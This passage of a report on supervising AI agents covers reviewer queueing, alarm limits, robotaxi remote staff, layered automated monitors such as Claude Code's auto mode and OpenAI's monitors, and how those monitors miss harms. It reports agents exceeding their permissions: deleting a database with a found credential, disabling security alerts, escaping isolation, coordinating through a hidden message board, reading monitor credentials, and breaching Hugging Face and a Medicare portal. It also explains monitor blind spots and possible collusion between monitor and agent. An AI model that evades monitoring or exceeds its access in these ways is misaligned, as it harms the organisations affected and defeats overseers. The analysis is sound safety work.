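Some cases can't wait for the evening, such as a command that an agent holds until someone approves it. Suppose one reviewer handles these, and each takes three minutes on average, so that the reviewer can handle 20 an hour. Queueing theory, which began with telephone exchanges, gives the average wait before the review starts. In the simplest model, the single-server queue, cases arrive at random and review times vary at random around their average. If λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle,

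mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

With 10 arrivals an hour, the mean wait is 10 / (20 × 10) = 0.05 hours, or 3 minutes. With 18, it is 18 / (20 × 2) = 0.45 hours, or 27 minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 33% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 64% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 80% |

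When arrivals rise from 10 an hour (the top row) to 18, they less than double, but the wait becomes nine times as long. This happens because cases arrive in clumps, and a reviewer can't use idle minutes to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. At 10 an hour, the reviewer is free half the time and soon works through a clump. At 18 an hour, the reviewer has only six free minutes in each hour, so a clump at ten o'clock may still be delaying cases at eleven. At 20 an hour, the queue grows without limit, even though the reviewer has just enough time on average to handle every case.

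Reviewers of urgent cases need idle time to answer promptly, so a manager would be mistaken to assign them more work just because they are idle for half the day.

The company can shorten the wait without hiring anyone. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean wait would halve. If two reviewers each receive 18 cases an hour in separate queues, the mean wait is 27 minutes, but it falls to about 13 minutes if they take all 36 from one queue.

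The model assumes that cases arrive independently, but agents often have problems at the same time. If a storage service fails and all 200 agents ask for help in the same minute, one reviewer needs ten hours to answer them, even on an otherwise quiet day.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The robotics researchers Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall worked on a measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise. It depends on how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level (*neglect time*) and how long a person needs to bring the performance back up (*interaction time*).

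fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a coding agent can work unattended for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the fan-out is 30 / 3 = 10. On this estimate, 20 people could supervise the 200 agents.

The estimate is too optimistic, because it holds only if each agent needs attention just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. The supervisor is then busy every minute of the day. If the times vary at random, as in the queue above, each of the ten agents waits about six minutes whenever it needs attention. With five agents per supervisor, the wait is about a minute and a half. Later versions of the formula add waiting time for this reason. It is also easy to leave switching time out of the basic formula. If the supervisor needs two minutes to recall what an agent was doing, interaction time rises from three minutes to five, and the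 fan-out falls from 10 to 6.4.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Zhu and Cai warn against using a model's time horizon to estimate it, because that figure is in human working time, comes from comparatively clean tasks and requires the model to succeed only half the time. A model with a time horizon of several hours may still need someone to check it after ten minutes.

Fan-out suits work that gets worse gradually. An agent that could delete a database at any moment has almost no safe neglect time for that harm, however good the rest of its work is.

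### Alarm rates in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have long experience of dividing one person's attention among many machines. The operator in a control room doesn't watch every valve. Instruments raise an alarm when a reading passes a set limit, and the operator responds. The main guides are the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, an industry publication now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings together limits from the American standard and EEMUA's third edition:

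| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when alarms come faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

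The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the reading return to normal. An operator can presumably start on the next alarm while waiting for a temperature to fall. Otherwise, alarms at this rate would keep the operator busy all the time, and the queueing formula would give an infinite wait.

Many plants exceed the target. Honeywell (2005) reported on 37 consoles in normal operation. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter averaged one or two. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives an average of 2.3 across a study of 37 consoles. HPOG's comparison gives higher figures, with averages of 5 to 9 alarms per ten minutes and peaks of 180 to 350.

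Peak alarm rates matter more than average rates. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. At a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, a lightning strike upset the process, and for several hours operators received an alarm every two or three seconds. Several of them failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled, and an explosion followed. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. This is about 125 alarms per person in ten minutes, far above the level rated poor in the guidance.

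If each person handled one alert every ten minutes, the company would need 20 people to answer the 120 alerts an hour from the earlier set-up with live alerts. The guidance was written for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust the limits. Some alerts about coding agents will take less than ten minutes to settle, but others, such as one about an unknown storage volume, could easily take longer.

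Operators make mistakes even when the number of alarms is manageable. *Control systems*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), gives a typical planning figure of one failure for every ten times an operator has to take the correct action in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm as low-integrity if it reduces risk by no more than a factor of ten. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat the alarm and the operator's response as part of a safety instrumented system, which has its own standard.

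These figures are for trained operators who respond to specific alarms. Anthropic's testers did far worse, so a deployer shouldn't assume a failure rate as low as one in ten for people who approve prompts for hours.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies are the closest current comparison because each runs a large fleet with few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one person for about 43 vehicles, including those parked or charging.

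These people respond to requests instead of monitoring the cars continuously. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of staff. Someone replies with information or advice, which the software may or may not use. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that replies take seconds on average and that the software resolves most requests itself before anyone replies. Tesla's remote staff also work from a queue of requests. Zoox describes its staff as monitoring the fleet but says they become involved only when a vehicle requests help.

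Waymo's figures imply an upper limit on the human attention each ride can get. With 70 people on duty at any time, staff work 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars complete about 400,000 rides. If the staff never paused and did nothing else, each ride could get 106 seconds of a person's time on average. The real figure must be lower, because some of the 70 also deal with collisions and the police.

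According to a comment on the website Human Progress, Waymo's ratio proves that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input. China, according to the same comment, long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though the rule has since loosened. Waymo's ratio shows that people rarely take part, but not how often someone watching would have found something to correct, because a car doesn't request help when it makes a mistake with high confidence. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also acted without asking anyone.

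Outsiders can't work out how close the staff are to overload. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo considers the numbers trade secrets and says a raw count of requests isn't material to understanding how well its software performs. That may be so, but outsiders need the request rate and the average handling time to use the queueing formula.

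Markey's office gives more attention to the signal delay between car and assistant, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds on average. Such delays matter a great deal when someone steers a car remotely, but much less when someone answers its questions, since the car can wait far longer for a person to be free. Assistants can also give wrong answers. The report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, two goals that can conflict when many cars are waiting.

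On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes what happened:

- From about noon, some signals were dark, but the cars had no notable problems.
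- At about 5 p.m., requests began to exceed their usual volume by a wide margin, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all of these involved dark signals. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Most cars handled the dark signals well, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 successfully. The backlog formed because the same event caused many cars to send requests at once, a possibility that the simple queueing model excludes.

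Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. This seems right, although the software determined how often the cars requested help. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars may have to move before others can.

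Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert addresses slow detection within the company, which took almost an hour after the surge to suspend service.

### A procedure for deployers

A company can combine these calculations before it puts agents to work.

1. List the harms the agents could cause. For each, estimate how long the damage takes to become permanent and what it would cost to reverse.
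2. Subtract the time people need to decide and act. The remainder is the longest acceptable detection delay, including any time in a queue. If nothing remains, the review has to come before the action.
3. Choose the coverage. If a single act can do the damage, review every act of that kind. A sample may be enough for harms that build up slowly.
4. Multiply the number of cases per hour by the hours each case takes. This gives the number of people who would be busy at once. Add people until the expected wait fits the deadline, and multiply by about 4.5 if the agents run day and night.
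5. Measure how many harmful acts the reviewers catch, for example with planted errors, and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

The table applies this to the 200 coding agents over an eight-hour day. The numbers of cases and the review times are invented.

| Harm | Time until permanent | Review | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent destroys a production database | None once the command runs | Every destructive command, before it runs | 12 an hour, 5 minutes each |
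| Agent deletes a needed file | 48 hours | Every file deletion, once a day | 300 a day, 1 minute each |
| Quality of the code declines | Two weeks | A random 50 of the day's 1,600 tasks | 6 minutes each |

If twelve destructive commands arrive an hour and each takes five minutes to check, one person working alone would have no spare time, and the queue would grow without limit. If two people share the queue, a command waits less than two minutes on average. Checking file deletions and doing quality checks each take five hours a day, so the company needs about four people on weekdays, plus someone to check deletions at the weekend.

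That is far fewer than 67, but only because the reviewers ignore almost everything else. If the agents cause a harm that nobody listed, a reviewer will probably see it only if it falls in the quality sample. The company also has to recognise destructive commands reliably, which is difficult when an agent can hide one inside a script.

If the company can't find four people, it has to change the system. It could run 100 agents instead of 200, which would cut destructive commands to six an hour and let one reviewer answer them after an average wait of five minutes. Zoox similarly makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. The company could also keep deleted files recoverable for longer, which would remove the need for weekend work.

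Narrower permissions may save the most staff time. If none of the agents can obtain a credential that lets them delete a production database, the company no longer needs the two people who review those commands. But the company also has to search for forgotten credentials, since PocketOS's agent used one it had found. Automated sorting can reduce the number of cases that reach people, though it also misses some cases and raises false alarms.

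The company should also decide what happens when nobody answers a system's request for help or permission. An agent does little harm while it waits for permission to delete a storage volume, but a robotaxi that waits in an intersection blocks traffic, even if waiting is the safest choice for the car. Aurora says its trucks are designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no remote assistant responds.

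The estimate needs updating as the fleet grows. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests during its early deployment and has said since the blackout that it is adjusting them to its current scale. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a related danger, practical drift, in which daily practice moves away from written procedure while things go well, leaving people unprepared when they suddenly need the procedure. At a company that began with 20 agents, a single reviewer received about one destructive command an hour and had plenty of time to investigate it. With 200 agents, the same reviewer receives twelve an hour and may start approving them without looking.

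## Automated monitors that select what people see

The company with 200 coding agents needed only about four reviewers because it had decided in advance which actions they would check. Software has to apply that decision, since nobody can sort 12,000 actions an hour by hand. A simple rule can pick out every command that contains the word "delete", but it will miss a deletion inside a script. Many automated monitors are therefore language models that read an agent's activity and judge what each action would do.

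### A cheap check first

Running a second model on everything the first one does takes a lot of computing. An early screen for conversations with Claude added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how the large developers screen their traffic. Developers reduce this load by arranging monitors in tiers. A check that needs little computing runs on everything, a stronger model examines what the first check flags, and people read whatever still looks suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which used a quick test to reject the vast majority of candidates and kept the heavier analysis for the ambiguous ones.

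The cheap check is often a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Google DeepMind's probe passes about 8% of traffic to a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Exstill* reports that the combination beats Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also finds that a combination beats either part alone across a range of budgets, and suggests spending the savings on a stronger second model or on human review. Training its probes on samples from the setting where they would be used improved them a good deal.

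The first tier is the weak point, because later tiers never see what it lets through. In that paper, the probe sends only the cases it is uncertain about to the next tier, so its confident errors go uncorrected. Developers can reduce this risk by setting the first tier to flag too many cases and using the second to clear the false alarms.

### Blocking and reporting

Some monitors check an action before it runs and can block it, so a harmful command they detect never takes effect. Others review finished work and report what they find. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the session ending. If an agent deleted a storage volume five minutes into an hour-long session, the alert could arrive up to 85 minutes after the deletion. By then, the company could restore the data only if the storage service still held it.

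A monitor that only reports can still use a larger model, take longer and judge each action by what came afterwards. This gives it a better chance of detecting a slow loss like the vending machine's, where each discount looked acceptable. A blocking monitor has to decide within seconds from what has happened so far, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic model that could tell an agent's good steps from its bad ones quite well and still reduce the agent's success when it was allowed to intervene.

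A company can also let a reporting monitor pause an agent. Pausing prevents the agent's next action, which helps if harm builds up over several steps, but it doesn't undo the action that raised the alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the 200 agents now work day and night, taking 288,000 actions a day. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, they take about 29 harmful actions a day. An automated monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

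- Harmful actions flagged: 28.8 × 0.9 ≈ 26
- Harmless actions flagged: 287,971 × 0.01 ≈ 2,880
- Share of alerts that are true: 26 / 2,906 ≈ 0.9%

The last figure is the monitor's *precision*. It is so low because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even the 1% of harmless actions that are flagged far outnumber the harmful ones. At three minutes each, the alerts take 145 hours of review a day. Six people would have to be reviewing at every moment, so the company would need to employ about 27. Each reviewer would see about 111 false alarms for every true one. People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, so the reviewers would probably dismiss some of the true alarms too.

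Catching all 29 harmful actions would raise the monitor's precision only to 1.0%. To make half the alerts correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless action in 11,000.

Published scores can hide this problem. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the standard model of signal detection theory, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, would catch about 96% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its precision in the example would still be below 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* examines this gap between a good test score and a usable alarm, and cites a detector that scored 0.998 but may not have been identifying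 malicious content.

### A second tier, or a larger unit

If a stronger model reads the 2,906 flagged actions and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, people receive 167 alerts a day. Of these, 23, or about one in seven, are for harmful actions. Reviewing all the alerts takes a little over eight hours. But the two tiers together catch only 81% of the harmful actions, because each misses some.

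Anthropic has published figures comparable to the assumed 5% for auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, even though harmless actions wrongly flagged by a first tier are presumably harder to clear than ordinary ones. Auto mode's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and only 0.4% were still flagged after the second stage, so about 5% of the false alarms remained. The second stage still flagged about 89% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

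The company could instead group the alerts by task. Each task has 60 actions, so the agents complete 4,800 tasks a day. If false alarms occur at random, the 2,880 false alarms will be spread across about 2,170 tasks, and grouping will save very little time because a task takes longer to review than an action. Grouping works much better if the false alarms are concentrated in fewer tasks. For instance, if one agent runs the same odd but harmless script forty times in a task, a reviewer can dismiss all forty alerts at once.

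In a third arrangement, the monitor judges each task as a whole and raises at most one alert per task. If each harmful action occurs in a different task, 0.6% of tasks contain one, which is sixty times the share of single actions that are harmful.

| Arrangement | Alerts a day | True alerts | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, single actions | 2,906 | 26 | 0.9% | 145 hours at 3 minutes each |
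| Two tiers, single actions | 167 | 23 | 14% | 8 hours at 3 minutes each |
| One monitor, whole tasks | 74 | 26 | 35% | 12 hours at 10 minutes each |

The bottom row assumes the same 90% and 1% as the top row, but 1% is much harder to achieve for a whole task. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of individual actions would raise at least one false alarm in 45% of harmless tasks. A monitor that reviews whole tasks also raises its alert only after the task is over, when the agent may already have deleted the database and written its summary.

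### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is a two-stage blocking monitor. Actions on a fixed list that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control can undo them. It checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

In Anthropic's monitor, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then answers only yes or no on whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it reads the same material again and reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the model because they might sway it toward a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's tools because they might contain hostile instructions someone planted in a file or web page.

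In the invented trace of the storage agent, the check would receive the user's request to free up space on the staging server and the command to delete vol-c19. It would not receive the agent's guess that vol-c19 "looks like an old staging copy", so the guess couldn't influence its decision. It also wouldn't receive the list of volumes, so it couldn't determine whether the agent had taken the identifier from a real list or made it up. Anthropic's rules treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, which would favour blocking the command.

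When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, at first without involving the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running where nobody can answer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the 200 agents would have about 1,150 needless blocks a day if every action went through the check, but most would lead only to a retry and take no human time. Three needless blocks in a row would occur about once in two months if blocks were independent, but would probably happen more often, because an agent that slightly rewords a blocked command is likely to have it blocked again.

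When Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks, the person it consults has a reason to look closely. That may make manual approval a better safeguard here than it was in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, where people who answered prompts missed most dangerous commands.

### What auto mode misses

Anthropic tested the check on 52 dangerous actions that agents had taken in its employees' real sessions, all of which went beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" is asking it to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't given it permission to overwrite the change's history.

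A stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests gave far worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond the user's authority and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Among the actions its classifier checked, the miss rate was 70.3%, which implies 64 misses. The other 51 misses were actions that auto mode lets through without a check, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

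More than half of the actions in the stress test were out of bounds, so the 81% figure doesn't represent ordinary use. Miss rates do appear to depend heavily on how clear the user's instructions are. Anthropic has since given the check more information, such as whether code is being sent to a public or private destination.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged real sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Auto mode may well have caused some of the difference, but users chose their own mode, and other factors could also have produced it.

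The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged each kind of session.

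The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The model that graded them could have made the same sort of mistake about consent as the check. A bias in the opposite direction is also possible, because auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, so its sessions may have contained more actions and more chances to do harm.

Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could account for that figure, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of containing a false block. An incident at Anthropic is better evidence. An agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs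 in progress, but auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI's internal coding agents can access some of the company's systems and read the code behind its safeguards. In March 2026, the company described a monitor that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' full conversations, including the chain of thought and tool calls, and classify anything suspicious by category and severity. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete runs by an agent) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

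If there were 20 million trajectories, moderate alerts came from one in 20,000, or about seven a day. People can easily review that many, and the number of false alarms at that level can't have been higher. But the alert count is almost no evidence of how much the monitor missed, because a monitor that never flagged anything would have produced even fewer alerts.

OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and some that no one had reported. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the hit rate, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose agents misbehaved 100 times, conspicuously in 20 cases and quietly in 80, and employees reported ten of the conspicuous cases. If the monitor flagged all 20 conspicuous cases and eight of the quiet ones, it would have matched every employee report and found 18 more cases, but its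 hit rate would be only 28%. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure misses with confidence on open-ended real traffic.

Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but that figure counted only internal coding traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that monitoring now covers most internal and external deployment, including all internal deployments that use tools.

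OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, names four layers:

- *Layer 0, activation probes*, which flag widely at the price of false alarms.
- *Layer 1, a model-based reviewer*, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- *Layer 2, an investigative agent*, which reconstructs the case and can run code in an isolated environment.
- *Layer 3, automated investigation*, which compares the agent's conversation with outside evidence such as network logs before it alerts anyone.

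The outermost layer of evidence matters because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that internal coding traffic and the most advanced training runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The reviewer reads them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit the delay when an agent works for hours without finishing a turn.

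In September, a model in a training run found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the real breach. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI had already studied the incident when it built the system.

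False alarms still limit which alerts page OpenAI's staff. According to Diario TI, only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other traffic page people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal coding agents. A person may therefore see an alert about a coding agent long after the system raises it. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. When customers use its most capable models, the system can pause a conversation and notify the customer, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff.

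### Patterns across many conversations

These monitors all check for problems in one case at a time. Other tools analyse many conversations together and show people what they have in common, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Sheahan (2026) describes one such tool from OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. Its reasoning models detect from users' responses that a model made a mistake, and then diagnose it.

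Users' complaints are plentiful and easy to collect, and nobody has to define the fault beforehand. But users complain only about what they notice. Someone who reads "Removed an unused staging volume, 310 GB freed" probably won't complain, even if the volume was in use.

The value of such a summary depends on how often the tool mislabels a conversation, and the same error rate can be harmless for one pattern and ruinous for another. Suppose a tool labels conversations with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If 5% of conversations contain a certain fault, it will report about 5.5%, which is close enough. If 0.1% contain the fault, it will report 1.1%, eleven times too many. An analyst who knows both rates can correct the total:

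true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For rare faults, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the analyst assumes a rate of 1% when it is actually 1.1%, the corrected figure comes out at 0.2%, twice the fault's true rate. It is safer to treat a reported pattern as a lead and read some of the conversations behind it. For the rare fault, about eight in a hundred of the flagged conversations would be genuine cases.

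### Checking the monitor

People who read only alerts and summaries see what the monitor reports, so they cannot tell whether a day without alerts means that the agents behaved well or that the monitor stopped working. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Monitors can also fail under attack. In Apollo Research's tests of auto mode with synthetic attacks, the miss rate was still 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check, down from 12%.

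A monitor built on a similar model may also share the agent's blind spots, just as two agents can both misjudge a volume by its size. More seriously, a model that hides its aims might, when used as a monitor, fail to report another copy doing the same. OpenAI said in March that it had found no evidence of aims beyond the assigned task, which would make this unlikely. But much of the evidence came from the monitor in question, so it can't show whether the monitor would report such aims.

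One remedy is to use different monitors together. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and an alert from either is enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both, or about one every three or four days in the example. If their mistakes are identical, 10% still get through, or three a day. The obvious way to get variety is to base the monitors on different models, but the other models may be worse at monitoring. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on its sister models Terra and Luna, though Diario TI notes that part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol. Auto mode gets some variety in another way, by withholding from the check the reasoning that may have misled the agent.

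Another remedy is to review some of the activity that no monitor flagged. OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity its probes clear. If the probes missed three harmful actions a day, this sample would include one about once a week. The next layer is a model, though, so any blind spot it shares with the probes would remain. People would have to read some of the unflagged activity themselves to find it.

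Such human audits, like any random sample, seldom catch rare harms. In the example with one monitor, about three of the 285,000 unflagged actions each day are harmful. A person who reads 1,000 unflagged actions a day, at 20 seconds each, spends five and a half hours reading and finds a harmful one about once every three months. However, audits soon reveal common faults that the monitor does not flag. If agents used unassigned credentials in 1% of their unflagged actions, the same reader would see about ten cases on the first day.

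For rare harms, planted test cases are more practical. If the company feeds 100 known harmful actions through its monitor and the monitor flags 90, the hit rate for that kind of action is probably between 83% and 94%. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also uses auditor agents to search for new ways to make a model misbehave and check whether the safeguards would detect the misbehaviour. Apollo Research withheld one set of its attacks from Anthropic so that Anthropic couldn't tune auto mode to those attacks.

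Tests with planted cases can still overstate how well a monitor works, because people plant only the failures they can think of and often make them too obvious. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but Tarre reports that the company considered the test easier than real deployments in several respects. The results also go out of date when the model changes. A probe depends on the activations of a particular model, so a company that gives its agents a new model has to test the monitor again, and possibly retrain it, before relying on the old hit rate.

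## Behaviour that monitoring misses or finds too late

Even a monitor with a high hit rate is useless if nobody runs it or acts on its alerts. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers in two incidents, and both times the evidence existed long before the right people had it. Money could have shortened those delays, but it would do much less about some other limits, such as when no record, however long, can show whether a requirement was met.

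### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes on a shared software store, and some reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
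| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in a test | On-call staff trace it to the test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity | Responders find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported |
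| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discovers the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It knows that AI agents did it, but not which model they used |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data are affected | Neither company knows whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A tool raises an alert about odd activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests within six hours | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face |
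| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Everyone |

Most of the records survived, including the agents' written reasoning. An alert went out two weeks before the attack, and staff traced it to the right test but let the test continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

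The decision of 27 June probably seemed more reasonable at the time. The test asked agents to exploit software, so staff had an innocent explanation for an alert about agents probing a network. The poor communication inside the company is harder to excuse. One team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had identified it in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it in early July.

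Stopping the June test might not have been enough anyway. On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline. It blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later, but within about a day agents had found another way out. OpenAI's bigger problem was that its agents were searching for weaknesses together.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents were also able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tampered with the sensors.

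### The Medicare portal

The second case did less damage but took longer to discover. It involved a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme.

- **18 June:** An OpenAI agent, researching public spending on medicines for an internal test, gets round the portal's blocks and reaches non-public files.
- **August:** OpenAI finds out while reviewing its models' past activity for misconduct.
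- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **15 September:** The agency reports the breach to Australia's cyber security centre.
- **19–20 September:** The prime minister's office hears of it, some days after the agency has contacted the minister for the public service.
- **23 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York.

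*OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* (Asianet Newsable), which relays ABC News, is the source for the dates of events within the Australian government. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the portal holds only aggregated data. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) adds that the agent may have affected three other government health websites, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own.

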